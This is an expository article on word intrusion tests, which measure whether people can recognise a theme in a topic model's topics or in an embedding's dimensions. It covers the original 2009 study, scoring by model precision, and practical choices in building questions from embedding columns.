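# Word intrusion tests for measuring the interpretability of representation dimensions

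## Word vectors, topics and what it means for a dimension to be interpretable

A word intrusion test measures whether people can recognise a meaning in one dimension of a representation. The tester takes the words that score highest on that dimension, adds a low-scoring word called the intruder, and asks a judge to find the word that does not belong. In an example from *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability* (Park, Bak and Oh, 2017), the intruder "bigram" is easy to spot among "daughter", "wife", "sister", "mother" and "son". If judges keep finding the intruder, the tester concludes that the other words share a meaning people can see. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) introduced the test in *Reading Tea Leaves* for topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a text collection into themes. Researchers have since applied it to word embeddings, which represent words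 as lists of numbers, and to the internal features of large neural networks.

### Words as rows in a table

The simplest word embedding is a table of counts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, build one by counting how often other words turn up near a given word. This is a corner of their table, with counts from Wikipedia:

| | computer | data | pie | sugar |
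|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that represents one word, and each column is a dimension. The rows carry meaning because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, which linguists noticed in the 1950s and now call the distributional hypothesis. Here the rows for "digital" and "information" are similar, and neither is much like the row for "cherry".

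The values in a column rank the vocabulary on that dimension. On the "pie" dimension, "cherry" comes first with 442, "strawberry" is second with 60, and the other two words have much lower values. The highest-ranked words are called the dimension's top words.

A full table of this kind has one column for every context word, often between 10,000 and 50,000, and most of its cells hold zero, so its vectors are called sparse. Most of the embeddings that later sections start from are dense. Algorithms such as word2vec and GloVe learn a few hundred columns from text, and nearly every word has a non-zero value in every column. These shorter vectors have more useful properties than the raw counts, but their columns have no headings like "pie" to show what they record. The obvious way to find out whether column 137 of a word2vec embedding stands for anything is to sort the vocabulary by its values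 in that column and read the top words.

### Topics as columns

A topic model yields a table of the same shape. Blei (2012), in *Probabilistic topic models*, defines a topic as a probability distribution over a fixed vocabulary, so every word has a probability under the topic and these probabilities add up to one. Each document is a mixture of topics. The model generates each word by drawing a topic at random in that document's proportions and then drawing a word from that topic. Fitting the model means inferring, from the words in the documents, the topics that probably produced them.

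In *Probabilistic Topic Models*, Steyvers and Griffiths extracted 300 topics from over 37,000 passages of educational text. In one topic, "red" has probability 0.202, "blue" 0.099, "green" 0.096 and "yellow" 0.073. Together, the topics form a matrix with words as rows and topics as columns, and a topic's top words are those with the highest probability in its column. A word can rank high in several topics, as "bank" might in one about money and another about rivers.

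A topic model doesn't name the topics it finds. When Blei fitted 100 topics to 17,000 articles from the journal *Science*, the top words in one were "human", "genome", "dna" and "genetic". A person labelled that topic "Genetics" afterwards; the algorithm had no information about subjects.

A topic's values are probabilities, so they cannot be negative, but most embeddings have no such limit. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, notes that one therefore has to consider both positive and negative values, which means a column has two ends where a theme might appear. Steyvers and Griffiths contrasted topics, which they considered individually interpretable, with the "arbitrary axes" of a spatial representation. The four topics they print support this view, but the claim that the other 296 are typically as clear rests on their own reading. The 2009 test was meant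 to replace that sort of assurance with a measurement.

### Columns with a theme and columns without one

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, built a dense embedding with 300 dimensions and a sparse one with 1,000, both from the same counts over a large collection of web pages. They then picked five dimensions from each at random and listed the top five words. Three from each side are enough to see the difference:

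| Dense embedding | Sparse embedding |
|---|---|
| well, long, if, year, watch | delhi, india, bombay, chennai, madras |
| plan, engine, e, rock, very | bristol, thames, southampton, brighton, poole |
| get, no, features, music, via | nosy, averse, leery, unsympathetic, snotty |

A reader can name the first sparse dimension (India and its cities) and the second (places in the south of England, plus a river). Most people will see disagreeable attitudes in the third, but its words are less closely related, since "averse" and "leery" differ a little in meaning from "nosy". No name fits the words "well, long, if, year, watch".

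### Good neighbours, unreadable dimensions

A dense embedding can capture which words are similar even when its individual dimensions are hard to interpret. Murphy and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of "pear" in one of their dense embeddings, that is, the words whose rows are most similar to its own, and found "mango", "plum", "cranberry", "blueberry" and "melon", all of them fruits. They then looked at the dimension on which "pear" has its largest weight. Its positive end begins with "action", "records" and "government", and its negative end with "sound", "need" and "s". These words have nothing to do with fruit and share no clear theme.

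In the sparse embedding, "pear" has its largest value, 0.84, on a dimension whose top words include "raspberry", "peach" and "mango". It has a smaller value, 0.10, on a dimension with "birch", "fir" and "spruce", since a pear is also a tree, and other dimensions cover prepared food. Yet the sparse and dense embeddings reached about the same peak performance on tests of word similarity and category membership, and the sparse ones needed at least 1,000 dimensions to get there, compared with only 200 to 300 for the dense ones.

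Good neighbours and unreadable columns can coexist because of how similarity works. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors u and v of length one it is a sum over all d dimensions:

cos(u, v) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

Rotating all the word vectors about the origin while keeping the axes fixed changes their coordinates but not the angles between them. A rotation multiplies each vector by an orthogonal matrix Q, one for which QQᵀ is the identity, so the dot product of any two word vectors u and v stays the same: (uQ)(vQ)ᵀ = uQQᵀvᵀ = uvᵀ.

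Suppose a space has two dimensions, with fruit words at (1, 0) and ship words at (0, 1), so that each dimension has a clear theme. Rotating all the vectors by 45 degrees moves the fruit words to (0.71, 0.71) and the ship words to (−0.71, 0.71). The angle between the two groups is still 90 degrees and every word keeps its nearest neighbours, but the top words of the second dimension are now a mix of fruit and ship words.

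Park and colleagues did the reverse with a real embedding, searching for rotations that leave each word and each column with only a few large values. Before rotation, the top words of a randomly chosen dimension in their 300-dimensional word2vec embedding were "householder", "asked", "indicted", "there" and "ethnic". After rotation, the top words of a randomly chosen dimension were "twitter", "facebook", "youtube", "myspace" and "internet". The correlation between the embedding's cosines and human similarity ratings was 0.374 both before and after rotation.

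Training such an embedding does not favour one rotation over another. Zobnin points out that the training objective typically depends only on products between vectors, which leaves infinitely many equivalent solutions, and that training a model twice on the same text may produce completely different columns. Researchers therefore cannot use a word similarity benchmark to tell a readable embedding from an unreadable one, and have to examine the columns one at a time.

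### Five ways to get the columns

Later sections compare dimensions from five methods. They differ mainly in what they demand of the columns.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) factors the input table X into three matrices, X = USVᵀ, and orders the dimensions by how much of the data they explain. The embedding keeps only the first few hundred columns of U. This method packs as much information as possible into those columns, and the "pear" column above is typical of the result.

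Non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE) is the sparse method of Murphy and colleagues. It searches for an embedding A and a dictionary D that minimise, summed over all words i,

‖Xᵢ − AᵢD‖² + λ‖Aᵢ‖₁

while no entry of A may fall below zero. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of the input. The second charges for the total size of the values in a word's vector, which drives most of them to exactly zero; λ sets the price. In the 1,000-dimensional version a word has non-zero values on 51 dimensions on average, so about 95% of the table is zeros. (The paper gives 99.95%, which does not fit its own counts.)

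Sparse overcomplete word vectors (SPOWV) make the same kind of trade-off but start from a finished dense embedding, so the original text isn't needed. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, turned 300-dimensional GloVe vectors into 3,000-dimensional ones in which 91% of the values are zero. "Overcomplete" means that the new vector is longer than the old one. A variant also prohibits negative values.

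*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) also starts from trained vectors but uses an autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Each vector of 300 numbers passes through a middle layer of 1,000 units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and serve as the new embedding. During training, one penalty keeps each unit's average output low, and another pushes individual outputs towards 0 or 1.

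Independent component analysis (ICA) began as a way to separate the voices in a recording of several people talking at once. Musil and Mareček (2022) explain in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* that a mixture of independent signals looks more like a normal distribution than the signals themselves do, so the algorithm searches for the directions in which the data look least normal and uses them as the new columns. Using ICA, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) found in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* that "ferrari" has large values on two axes, one with "cars" as its top word and the other with "italian".

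Comparing ICA with principal component analysis (PCA), which is SVD on data with the averages subtracted, also illustrates the point about rotation. Once both have rescaled the data to equal variance, their outputs differ only by a rotation, so the cosines are the same. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) took the pair "ultraviolet" and "light", whose cosine is 0.485 under either method. Under ICA, a single axis, which they interpreted as "spectrum", contributes 0.296 (the product of the two words' values on that axis, 0.535 and 0.554), and most other axes contribute almost nothing. Under PCA, the 0.485 is the sum of many small products spread over the 300 axes.

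The argument for expecting sparse, non-negative columns to be readable comes from psychology. When experimenters ask people to list the properties of a concrete thing, the pooled lists contain only about 10 to 20 entries, and Murphy and colleagues add that storing what a thing lacks, such as the fact that dogs have no wheels, would be wasteful. A representation built the same way would give each word a few positive properties and zeros elsewhere. Sparsity and non-negativity are therefore plausible aids to readability, but they aren't necessary, since the rotated vectors of Park and colleagues and the components of ICA keep their negative values and still produce columns that people can name.

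### When a dimension counts as interpretable

The intrusion test uses a modest working definition in which a dimension is interpretable if people see what its top words have in common. Faruqui and colleagues require the top-ranking words to show semantic or syntactic groupings. Subramanian and colleagues set a slightly stronger requirement, that each dimension denote a concept. They add that dense embeddings do capture the structure of meaning, but not in single dimensions.

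Grammatical themes count under this definition. One of the rotated dimensions of Park and colleagues has the top words "that", "which", "when", "where" and "but". Narrow themes count too, so whether a dimension meets the definition can depend on which people judge it. Musil and Mareček found an ICA component, in an embedding trained largely on news text, whose top words are surnames of famous people called David. A judge who follows the news may spot the theme, while another will see a list of unrelated names.

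Some word lists are hard to judge by eye. Faruqui and colleagues, for example, give "naval, industrial, technological, marine" as a dimension of their sparse vectors, and they call their preference for the sparse groupings subjective. An intrusion question replaces this opinion with an answer that can be marked right or wrong.

A right answer can also be luck, so every score needs a baseline. The chance level is the expected score of judges who pick uniformly at random. It is one sixth when the question shows six words, as in the test of Murphy and colleagues, and one fifth when it shows five, as in the tests of Faruqui and colleagues, Subramanian and colleagues, and Musil and Mareček. Musil and Mareček tested both ends of 512 components, which makes 1,024 questions, and random guessing would get about 205 of them right.

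The same percentage can therefore mean different things in different studies. A score of 20% is chance level with five words per question and slightly above chance with six. Small samples also make scores harder to interpret. On 300 six-word questions, guessing yields 50 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so a result of 56 would not show that anyone saw a theme.

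## The original test: finding the odd word out in a topic

In 2009 researchers usually compared topic models by how well they predicted text, because there is no list of correct topics for a collection such as a newspaper archive. *Evaluation Methods for Topic Models* (Wallach, Murray and colleagues, 2009) describes the standard method, which is to fit a model to some of the documents, hold out the rest, and calculate how probable the model makes the held-out documents. This number is the held-out likelihood, and a better model gives a higher one on average. Many papers report it as perplexity, a rescaled version in which lower is better.

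Held-out likelihood needs no judges and works for choosing the number of topics as well as for comparing models. Chang and colleagues objected that it ignores the topics themselves. To predict a word w in a document d, a model adds up the contributions of all its topics z:

p(w | d) = Σ_z p(w | z) · p(z | d)

Quite different sets of topics can give the same sum, much as quite different columns can give the same cosines between word vectors.

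Meanwhile, people who used topic models were reading the topics. Rexa, a search engine for scholarly papers, displayed topics alongside documents, and other researchers explored themes in the scientific literature using topics they judged historically relevant. Most papers that introduced a new model printed a few of its topics as examples or simply asserted that the topics were meaningful.

### Building the question

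To make a question, Chang and colleagues pick a topic at random from a fitted model and take its five most probable words. They draw an intruder at random from words with a low probability in this topic but a high probability in some other topic. They shuffle the six words, and the judge clicks on the one that does not belong.

The intruder must have a low probability in the tested topic, which makes it less likely to share the topic's theme. If the intruder in a topic about farm animals were "sheep", no judge could find it, however clear the theme. The intruder must also have a high probability in another topic, which keeps out rare words. A judge might pick "sextant" from a list of animals because it is the only unusual word, without noticing what the others have in common. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, made the second requirement stricter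 by also matching the intruder's frequency to the average frequency of the topic's top words.

Chang and colleagues illustrate the test with two sets of words:

- dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow
- car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire

Most people readily pick "apple" from the first set because the other five are animals. No five words in the second set belong together, so Chang and colleagues assumed that people would choose more or less at random.

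Judges were instructed to consider the words' meanings and ignore grammar and spelling. Researchers later used a broader definition of interpretability for embeddings, under which a column of conjunctions counts as having a theme. After answering, judges could see the "correct" answer, which the interface presented as another user's response. Chang and colleagues added this to make the task more engaging, and found in small experiments that it did not bias the answers.

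### Model precision

The score for a topic is the share of judges who find the intruder. For topic k of model m, with S judges,

MPₖᵐ = (1/S) Σₛ 1(iₖ,ₛᵐ = ωₖᵐ)

where ωₖᵐ is the true intruder, iₖ,ₛᵐ is the word that judge s picked, and 1(·) equals one if the two match and zero otherwise. Chang and colleagues call this model precision. Suppose eight judges see the animal question, and seven click "apple" while one clicks "horse". The precision is then (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/8 = 0.875. With eight judges a topic can only score 0, 0.125, 0.25 and so on up to 1.

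Such coarse scores are weak evidence about a single topic. If all eight judges guess, the expected precision is one sixth, but there is a 23% chance that none of them finds the intruder and a 3% chance that at least four do. Among 50 meaningless topics, one or two would therefore reach 0.5 by luck. An average over 50 topics varies much less, so it is a better basis for comparing models.

The formula also simplifies what the judges saw. Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), who reused the original data in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, report that the displayed words, including the intruder, varied slightly between judges. The true intruder therefore depends on the judge as well as the topic. This helps because one unusually easy or hard intruder cannot decide a topic's whole score.

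In one 50-topic model fitted to the *New York Times*, a topic with the top words "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting" had high precision. A topic about politics had low precision. Its top words included "taxis", which seven of the eight judges mistook for the intruder.

### Topic intrusion

Word intrusion tests the topics but not how the model assigns them to documents, so Chang and colleagues designed a second task, topic intrusion. The judge reads a document's title and roughly its first 500 characters, then sees four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the topics with the largest shares in the document according to the model. The judge has to find the fourth, the intruder, which is chosen at random from the topics with a low share. The score, called the topic log odds, is the logarithm of the intruder's share minus the logarithm of the share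 of the topic the judge picked, averaged over judges. In an example from their conference talk, Chang and colleagues give the intruder a share of 0.05. A judge who picks it scores log(0.05/0.05) = 0, the maximum. Picking a topic with a share of 0.15 scores −1.1, and picking one that makes up half the document scores −2.3, so the penalty grows with the share of the topic wrongly picked. Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2018) later automated this task in *Topic Intrusion for Automatic Topic Model Evaluation*.

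### The models, the texts and the judges

Chang and colleagues compared three topic models that differ in their assumptions about each document's topic proportions. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) makes no assumption and fits each document's proportions separately, so its number of parameters grows with the size of the collection. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes the proportions are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which makes the topics' shares nearly independent of one another.

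The correlated topic model (CTM) drops LDA's assumption that topics occur nearly independently. Lafferty and Blei (2005) motivated it in *Correlated Topic Models* by observing that a document about genetics is more likely to also be about disease than about x-ray astronomy. CTM replaces the Dirichlet with a distribution that can represent such links. It already had a good record on prediction. *A correlated topic model of Science* (2007) reports that CTM fit articles from *Science* better than LDA did, and that its likelihood kept improving up to about 90 topics, while LDA's peaked near 30.

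Chang and colleagues fitted each model to two collections with 50, 100 and 150 topics, for a total of 18 fitted models. One collection held 8,447 *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, totaling about one million words, and the other held 10,000 Wikipedia articles, totaling about three million. They removed very common words, words that occurred in fewer than five documents, and all proper nouns. They removed the proper nouns because people in early experiments had needed too much encyclopedic knowledge to succeed. The published scores therefore don't cover topics built around names, which are common in news.

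The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people, usually without special training, do small jobs for a fee. Each job had ten questions and paid between 7 and 15 cents, and eight workers did each job, so eight judgements on one topic cost about 6 to 12 cents in pay. According to the slides of the talk, the workers saw 50 topics from each fitted model, or 900 in total. Lau and colleagues count 900 for each collection, which is every topic the models produced. On either count, the workers' pay for the whole word intrusion experiment was at most about $220.

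### Better predictions, less readable topics

Before turning to the judges, Chang and colleagues measured prediction in two ways on the 20% of documents they had held back. The first number in each cell below is the average log likelihood per word, where higher (closer to zero) is better. For the second, they ranked the whole vocabulary by the probability the model gave each word in a document, then averaged the ranks of the words that occurred in it, so lower is better.

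| Collection and number of topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 50 | −7.321 / 784 | −7.334 / 789 | −7.338 / 796 |
| *New York Times*, 100 | −7.276 / 778 | −7.265 / 762 | −7.283 / 785 |
| *New York Times*, 150 | −7.248 / 777 | −7.247 / 756 | −7.238 / 770 |
| Wikipedia, 50 | −7.526 / 962 | −7.533 / 937 | −7.538 / 976 |
| Wikipedia, 100 | −7.463 / 936 | −7.439 / 880 | −7.475 / 952 |
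| Wikipedia, 150 | −7.427 / 930 | −7.387 / 852 | −7.436 / 945 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that CTM generally predicts best. It has the best rank in five of the six rows but the best likelihood in only three, and the margins are small. Even in the last row, where its lead over LDA is largest, CTM assigns the average word only about 4% more probability, assuming the logarithms are natural.

The judges put the models in a different order. LDA had the highest precision in most of the six comparisons, and CTM, the best predictor overall, did worst. The precision of pLSI fell as the number of topics grew, which Chang and colleagues attributed to overfitting, or adapting too closely to the training documents. The models' average precisions were roughly between 0.65 and 0.80, about four times chance or more, so people could see a theme in most topics, even those of CTM. LDA and pLSI also generally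 beat CTM on topic intrusion.

Chang and colleagues then plotted precision against likelihood and drew a trend line for each model. The lines slope downwards, so the researchers concluded that models often trade interpretability for likelihood. But each line rests on only three points per collection, one for each number of topics. Adding topics generally raised the likelihood, but it also made the topics more fine-grained, which the researchers themselves said made them less useful to people. The slope may therefore reflect the effect of having more topics rather than a conflict between prediction and meaning as such. The trend was even weaker for topic intrusion, where scores for LDA and pLSI were nearly constant whatever the number of topics. The slides of the talk state the finding more cautiously: higher likelihood does not imply higher interpretability. The data support that version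 well, and it was enough to show that held-out likelihood could not replace a test with people.

Chang and colleagues compared precision with two measures from WordNet, a database that lists the senses of English words and arranges them in a hierarchy. Both correlated only weakly with precision, so they would have been poor substitutes for human judges. The number of senses of the displayed words had a rank correlation of −0.235 with precision, meaning that questions with ambiguous words tended to be harder. For the average similarity of the words in the hierarchy, the correlation was only 0.109. This is likely in part because a topic's words often belong to the same scene without being the same kind of thing. An artist is a person, a museum is an institution and a painting is an object, so the hierarchy places them far apart, but judges easily saw the connection.

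### Why the correlated model may have done worst

Chang and colleagues suggest that CTM's low precision may come partly from how they chose intruders. An intruder must be probable in some other topic, and in CTM that topic may be closely correlated with the one being tested. For example, if a model has one topic about genetics and another about disease, "patients" could be improbable in the first and probable in the second. It would then qualify as an intruder for the genetics topic, but a judge who sees it among "gene", "dna" and "genome" may hesitate to pick it. The low score would then reflect the difficulty of spotting that intruder, even though the topic itself is clear.

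They did not test this explanation, but a 2026 experiment by Prouteau and colleagues is relevant to it. Five philosophy students answered 330 intrusion questions about topics from six other kinds of model, all fitted to journals in the philosophy of science. Prouteau and colleagues measured each intruder's similarity to the topic's top words as the cosine between their embeddings. Judges found similar intruders less often, as the explanation predicts, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.145, p = 0.0079). Adjusting the scores for this similarity did not change the ranking of the six kinds of model. CTM was not among them, so similarity could have lowered its scores more, but the result gives little reason to think that the choice of intruder explains most of CTM's deficit.

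The explanation also fits topic intrusion poorly. In that task, the intruder must be a topic with a low share in the document, and a topic strongly correlated with the document's main topics would usually have a high share. Yet CTM did worse on topic intrusion too.

### What became of the conflict

*A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024) reports that perplexity has lost popularity as a way to evaluate topic models, partly because of the 2009 findings. The survey gives two other reasons: different models compute likelihood in incompatible ways, and most people use topic models to analyse documents rather than to predict new ones.

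Later work still finds the trade-off, though a model trained for both coherence and prediction may avoid it. In *Continual Neural Topic Model* (2025), raising one setting of a model from 0.10 to 0.90 improved the quality of its topics but worsened its predictions on two collections of research papers. *Coherence-Aware Neural Topic Modeling* (2018) describes a model whose training also rewards topics with related top words. Its topics were substantially more coherent than those of comparable models, at a similar perplexity. The experiment measured coherence automatically, from how often words occur together, so it does not establish that people would have found more intruders.

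## Building an intrusion question from an embedding dimension

Chang and colleagues chose the words for their questions by probability, but the values in an embedding column are not probabilities. They often include negative numbers, and their scale can differ between columns, so 0.3 may be high in one column and middling in another. Murphy and colleagues therefore chose the words by rank when they applied the test to word embeddings in 2012.

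### The recipe

1. Take one column of the embedding and sort the whole vocabulary by its values, from highest to lowest.
2. Keep the first five words.
3. Draw the intruder from the words in the bottom half of this list that are also in the top tenth of some other column.
4. Shuffle the six words and ask a judge which one does not belong.

One question from a 1,000-dimensional sparse embedding contained the words "bathroom", "closet", "attic", "balcony", "quickly" and "toilet". The intruder was "quickly", and the other words were parts of a house.

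The following table is made up to show the steps on ten words and three dimensions:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| trout | 2.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| salmon | 1.9 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| cod | 1.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| herring | 1.6 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| bass | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| rain | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| cloud | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| flute | −0.3 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| violin | −0.5 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
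| carpet | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The rows are already sorted by dimension 1. Its top five words are the fish, from "trout" to "bass", and its bottom half runs from "rain" to "carpet". With ten words, the top tenth of a column is a single word, which is "violin" for dimension 2 and "rain" for dimension 3. Only these two words can be the intruder. "Carpet" has the lowest value on dimension 1, but it isn't first in any other column, so the rule excludes it. If the draw gives "violin", the judge might see "cod, violin, trout, bass, herring, salmon".

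The ranks also depend on whether the tester first rescales each word's vector to length one. On dimension 2, "violin" ranks above "flute", 1.9 to 1.6. After rescaling, "flute" ranks higher, 0.95 to 0.94, because a smaller share of its length lies in the other two columns. It then replaces "violin" as a possible intruder for dimension 1. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning of Interpretable Word Embeddings*, left the vectors as they were, while Yamagiwa and colleagues rescaled them before choosing words.

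### How many top words to show

Luo and colleagues also showed five top words, which gives a one in six chance of guessing the intruder. Most later studies, including those of Faruqui and colleagues and Subramanian and colleagues, show four, which raises the chance to one in five. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) shows only three, which raises it to one in four.

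With a shorter list, a dimension also needs fewer related words to score well. On dimension 2 in the made-up table, only three words are instruments. With four top words and "rain" as the intruder, the question is "violin, flute, bass, carpet, rain". A judge who recognises the instruments still has to guess between "carpet" and "rain", and will be right half the time. With five top words, the list also includes "cloud", and the judge will be right a third of the time. A real vocabulary has thousands of words, so most themes have more than enough words for a list of five, but a narrow one may not. Adjusting two studies' scores for chance therefore doesn't make them fully comparable if one used four top words and the other five.

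### Which dimensions to test

Murphy and colleagues wrote a question for every dimension of their embeddings with up to 300 dimensions, and for 300 randomly chosen dimensions of each larger one. Subramanian and colleagues also sampled 300 dimensions, out of 1,000. Gupta and Rao (2021), in *SEMIE*, sampled 100 from each of their embeddings, whose sparse versions had 1,030 to 1,390 dimensions. If judges could solve half of all the dimensions in an embedding of about 1,000, a random sample of 300 would estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points 95% of the time, and a sample of 100 to within about 9.

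Faruqui and colleagues instead took the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each embedding. In sparse embeddings, this favours dimensions that many words share over narrow ones. If a fraction q of the words have the value a in a column and the rest have zero, the column's variance is a²q(1 − q), which is 0.09a² when q is 0.1 but only about 0.01a² when q is 0.01. In dense embeddings, choosing by variance can favour dimensions that record something other than meaning. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that the top few PCA axes, which have the most variance, encode word frequency.

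The selection also covers very different shares of the embeddings that Faruqui and colleagues compared. Two of their dense embeddings went from 300 dimensions to 3,000 when made sparse, and the other two went from 50 to 500 and from 48 to 960. Twenty-five dimensions are about half of the smallest dense embedding but less than 1% of the largest sparse ones. The scores describe only the most variable dimensions of each embedding, so the typical sparse dimension could be more or less clear than they suggest.

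### Which end to read

In the made-up table, the top words of dimension 2 are instruments and its four lowest words are all fish, but the recipe tests only the top words.

For dense embeddings, which end of a dimension counts as the top can be arbitrary. In SVD, reversing the signs of one column of U and the matching column of V leaves the product USVᵀ unchanged, so the software could have returned either version. The recipe doesn't test for a theme at the negative end. Non-negative embeddings don't have this problem, so the recipe may slightly favour them in a comparison. This probably doesn't explain much of their advantage, though, since the SVD dimension for "pear" that Murphy and colleagues printed has no clear theme at either end.

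Ranking words by absolute value is a poor solution because it mixes the two ends of the dimension. On dimension 2 it would select "violin", "flute", "bass", "salmon" and "herring". Subramanian and colleagues ranked words this way when they printed examples from dense embeddings, which may have made those dimensions look less coherent than they were. They sorted by signed value for their intrusion questions.

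A better option is to write a separate question for each end, as Musil and Mareček did for ICA. They assigned each word to the component where its absolute value is largest, then checked which side of each component the assigned words were on. On about 360 of the 512 components, more than 70% of the assigned words were on the same side. The other components had fewer assigned words, spread over both sides, and they suspect that these components mostly contain noise. So an ICA component usually makes sense at only one end, and the sign that determines which end is arbitrary.

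Testing both ends limits the score an embedding can reach. Musil and Mareček put the maximum at around 50%, since at most one end of each component should have a theme. Lucky guesses raise this limit. If all 512 components had a theme at one end, perfect judges would solve those 512 questions and guess a fifth of the other 512 correctly, for a total of about 60%. With only 360 such components, the total would be about 48%. A score of 45% could therefore be near the maximum in this design but mediocre in a study that asks one question per dimension.

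Yamagiwa and colleagues avoid the second question by choosing in advance which end of each ICA axis to read. They calculate the axis's skewness, which is the average cube of its values once they have mean zero and variance one. Skewness is positive when the long tail of extreme values is at the positive end. They flip any axis with negative skewness, then read only the top words of each axis. This works for one-sided components, but it would miss a second theme on a dimension that has two. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) describes an automatic score that uses both the top and bottom ranks.

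### Which words may appear

In *Word Equations*, Templeton (2020) starts with the 20,000 most frequent words. Before writing any questions, he removes words that have only one letter, are not in lower case, or contain anything other than unaccented letters. A typical question lists "beetle", "insect", "devote", "bee" and "ants".

Such a filter keeps rare words and fragments out of the question. Murphy and colleagues did not exclude single letters, and one of their SVD dimensions had "e" among its top five words. But filtering after training also changes what the test measures, because the question may no longer show the dimension's real top words. One dimension in the embedding of Luo and colleagues has the top words "Franz", "Johann", "Wilhelm", "Friedrich" and "von". The theme is clearly German names, but Templeton's filter would remove every word except "von". His own embedding has a dimension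 that represents capitalisation, and a question made only of lower-case words cannot show what that dimension's top words have in common.

Filtering before training avoids this mismatch. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* describes removing words before building the embedding if they have fewer than three characters or occur fewer than 20 times, so they cannot be among any dimension's top words. Gupta and Rao's method inserts artificial marker words into the training text, so they had to filter after training, deleting the markers from the embedding before making the questions.

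Lower case can make a theme harder to see. In a question from Gupta and Rao, based on complaints about cars, the words are "hyundai", "crumbled", "spectra", "suzuki" and "kia". The intruder is "crumbled", but a judge who doesn't know that the Spectra was a Kia model might pick "spectra".

Different forms of the same word can make a question too easy. In one of Murphy and colleagues' sparse dimensions, the top words are "inhibitor", "inhibitors", "antagonists", "receptors" and "inhibition". Three of the five begin with the same letters, so a judge can rule them out as intruders without knowing any biochemistry. Merging word forms before training would prevent this, but it would also hide dimensions that record grammar.

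### Where the intruder rule weakens

The top-tenth condition serves to keep out obscure words, as the matching condition did for topics. It excludes many words when the embedding has only a few columns, but almost none when the embedding has hundreds.

If a word's ranks in different columns are independent, its chance of missing the top tenth of any one column is 0.9. In an embedding with k dimensions, its chance of missing the top tenth of all the other columns is 0.9 to the power k − 1. For three dimensions this is 81%, so the rule that an intruder must rank in the top tenth of another column excludes most words. For 1,000 dimensions it is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so the rule excludes none. Real columns are not independent, and a word whose values are all close to zero may miss more top tenths than this calculation predicts, but the rule still excludes few words when there are many dimensions.

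In a sparse embedding, the condition fails for a simpler reason that doesn't depend on independence. The vocabulary of Murphy and colleagues has 35,560 words, so the top tenth of a column is 3,556 words. Their counts of non-zero words give the following picture:

| Embedding | Non-zero words in an average column | Zeros in the top tenth | Chance of missing every other top tenth, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
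| SVD, 300 dimensions | 35,560 | none | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| NNSE, 50 dimensions | 6,422 | none | 0.6% |
| NNSE, 300 dimensions | 3,419 | about 140 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| NNSE, 1,000 dimensions | 1,818 | about 1,740 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |

In the largest embedding, the words with non-zero values in an average column fill just over half of its top tenth, so some words with a value of zero take the remaining places and qualify too. Any non-zero value in such a column, however small, is enough for a word to qualify, and the average word has non-zero values in 51 columns.

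The bottom half of an average column in this embedding is all zeros. This suits the test, because a zero means that the word has no part in the dimension. But about 33,700 words are tied at zero, and the recipe has no rule for ordering them. If the software leaves tied words in their original order and the vocabulary runs from common to rare, the bottom half will contain the rarer words. The intruder will then tend to be rare, which the top-tenth condition was supposed to prevent. Ordering the ties at random would solve this. Ties can also occur at the top in the embeddings of Subramanian and colleagues, because their method caps every value at 1. If ten words reach the cap, the choice of the four "top" words among them is arbitrary.

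Later studies have nevertheless kept the rule. Subramanian and colleagues used it with 1,000 dimensions and Gupta and Rao with up to 1,390, and *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) uses the same two thresholds for ICA axes. With so many dimensions, the intruder is nearly a random pick from the bottom half, and a single draw can decide whether a dimension passes. Yamagiwa and colleagues averaged their automatic score over ten draws, but doing the same with human judges would mean paying for ten times as many answers.

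Templeton dropped the top-tenth condition and drew the intruder from anywhere in the bottom half. He probably lost little, since his filter had already removed the less frequent words. Musil and Mareček instead kept a top-tenth condition but did not require a low rank on the tested component. They picked another component and one of its ends at random, then drew the intruder from the top tenth there. This favours words that rank high in many columns, however many columns there are. If ranks are independent, one intruder in ten will also be in the top tenth of the end under test. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the test to features of a neural network that works with proteins, similarly reports that the tested feature was active somewhere in the intruder in 5.8% of the questions.

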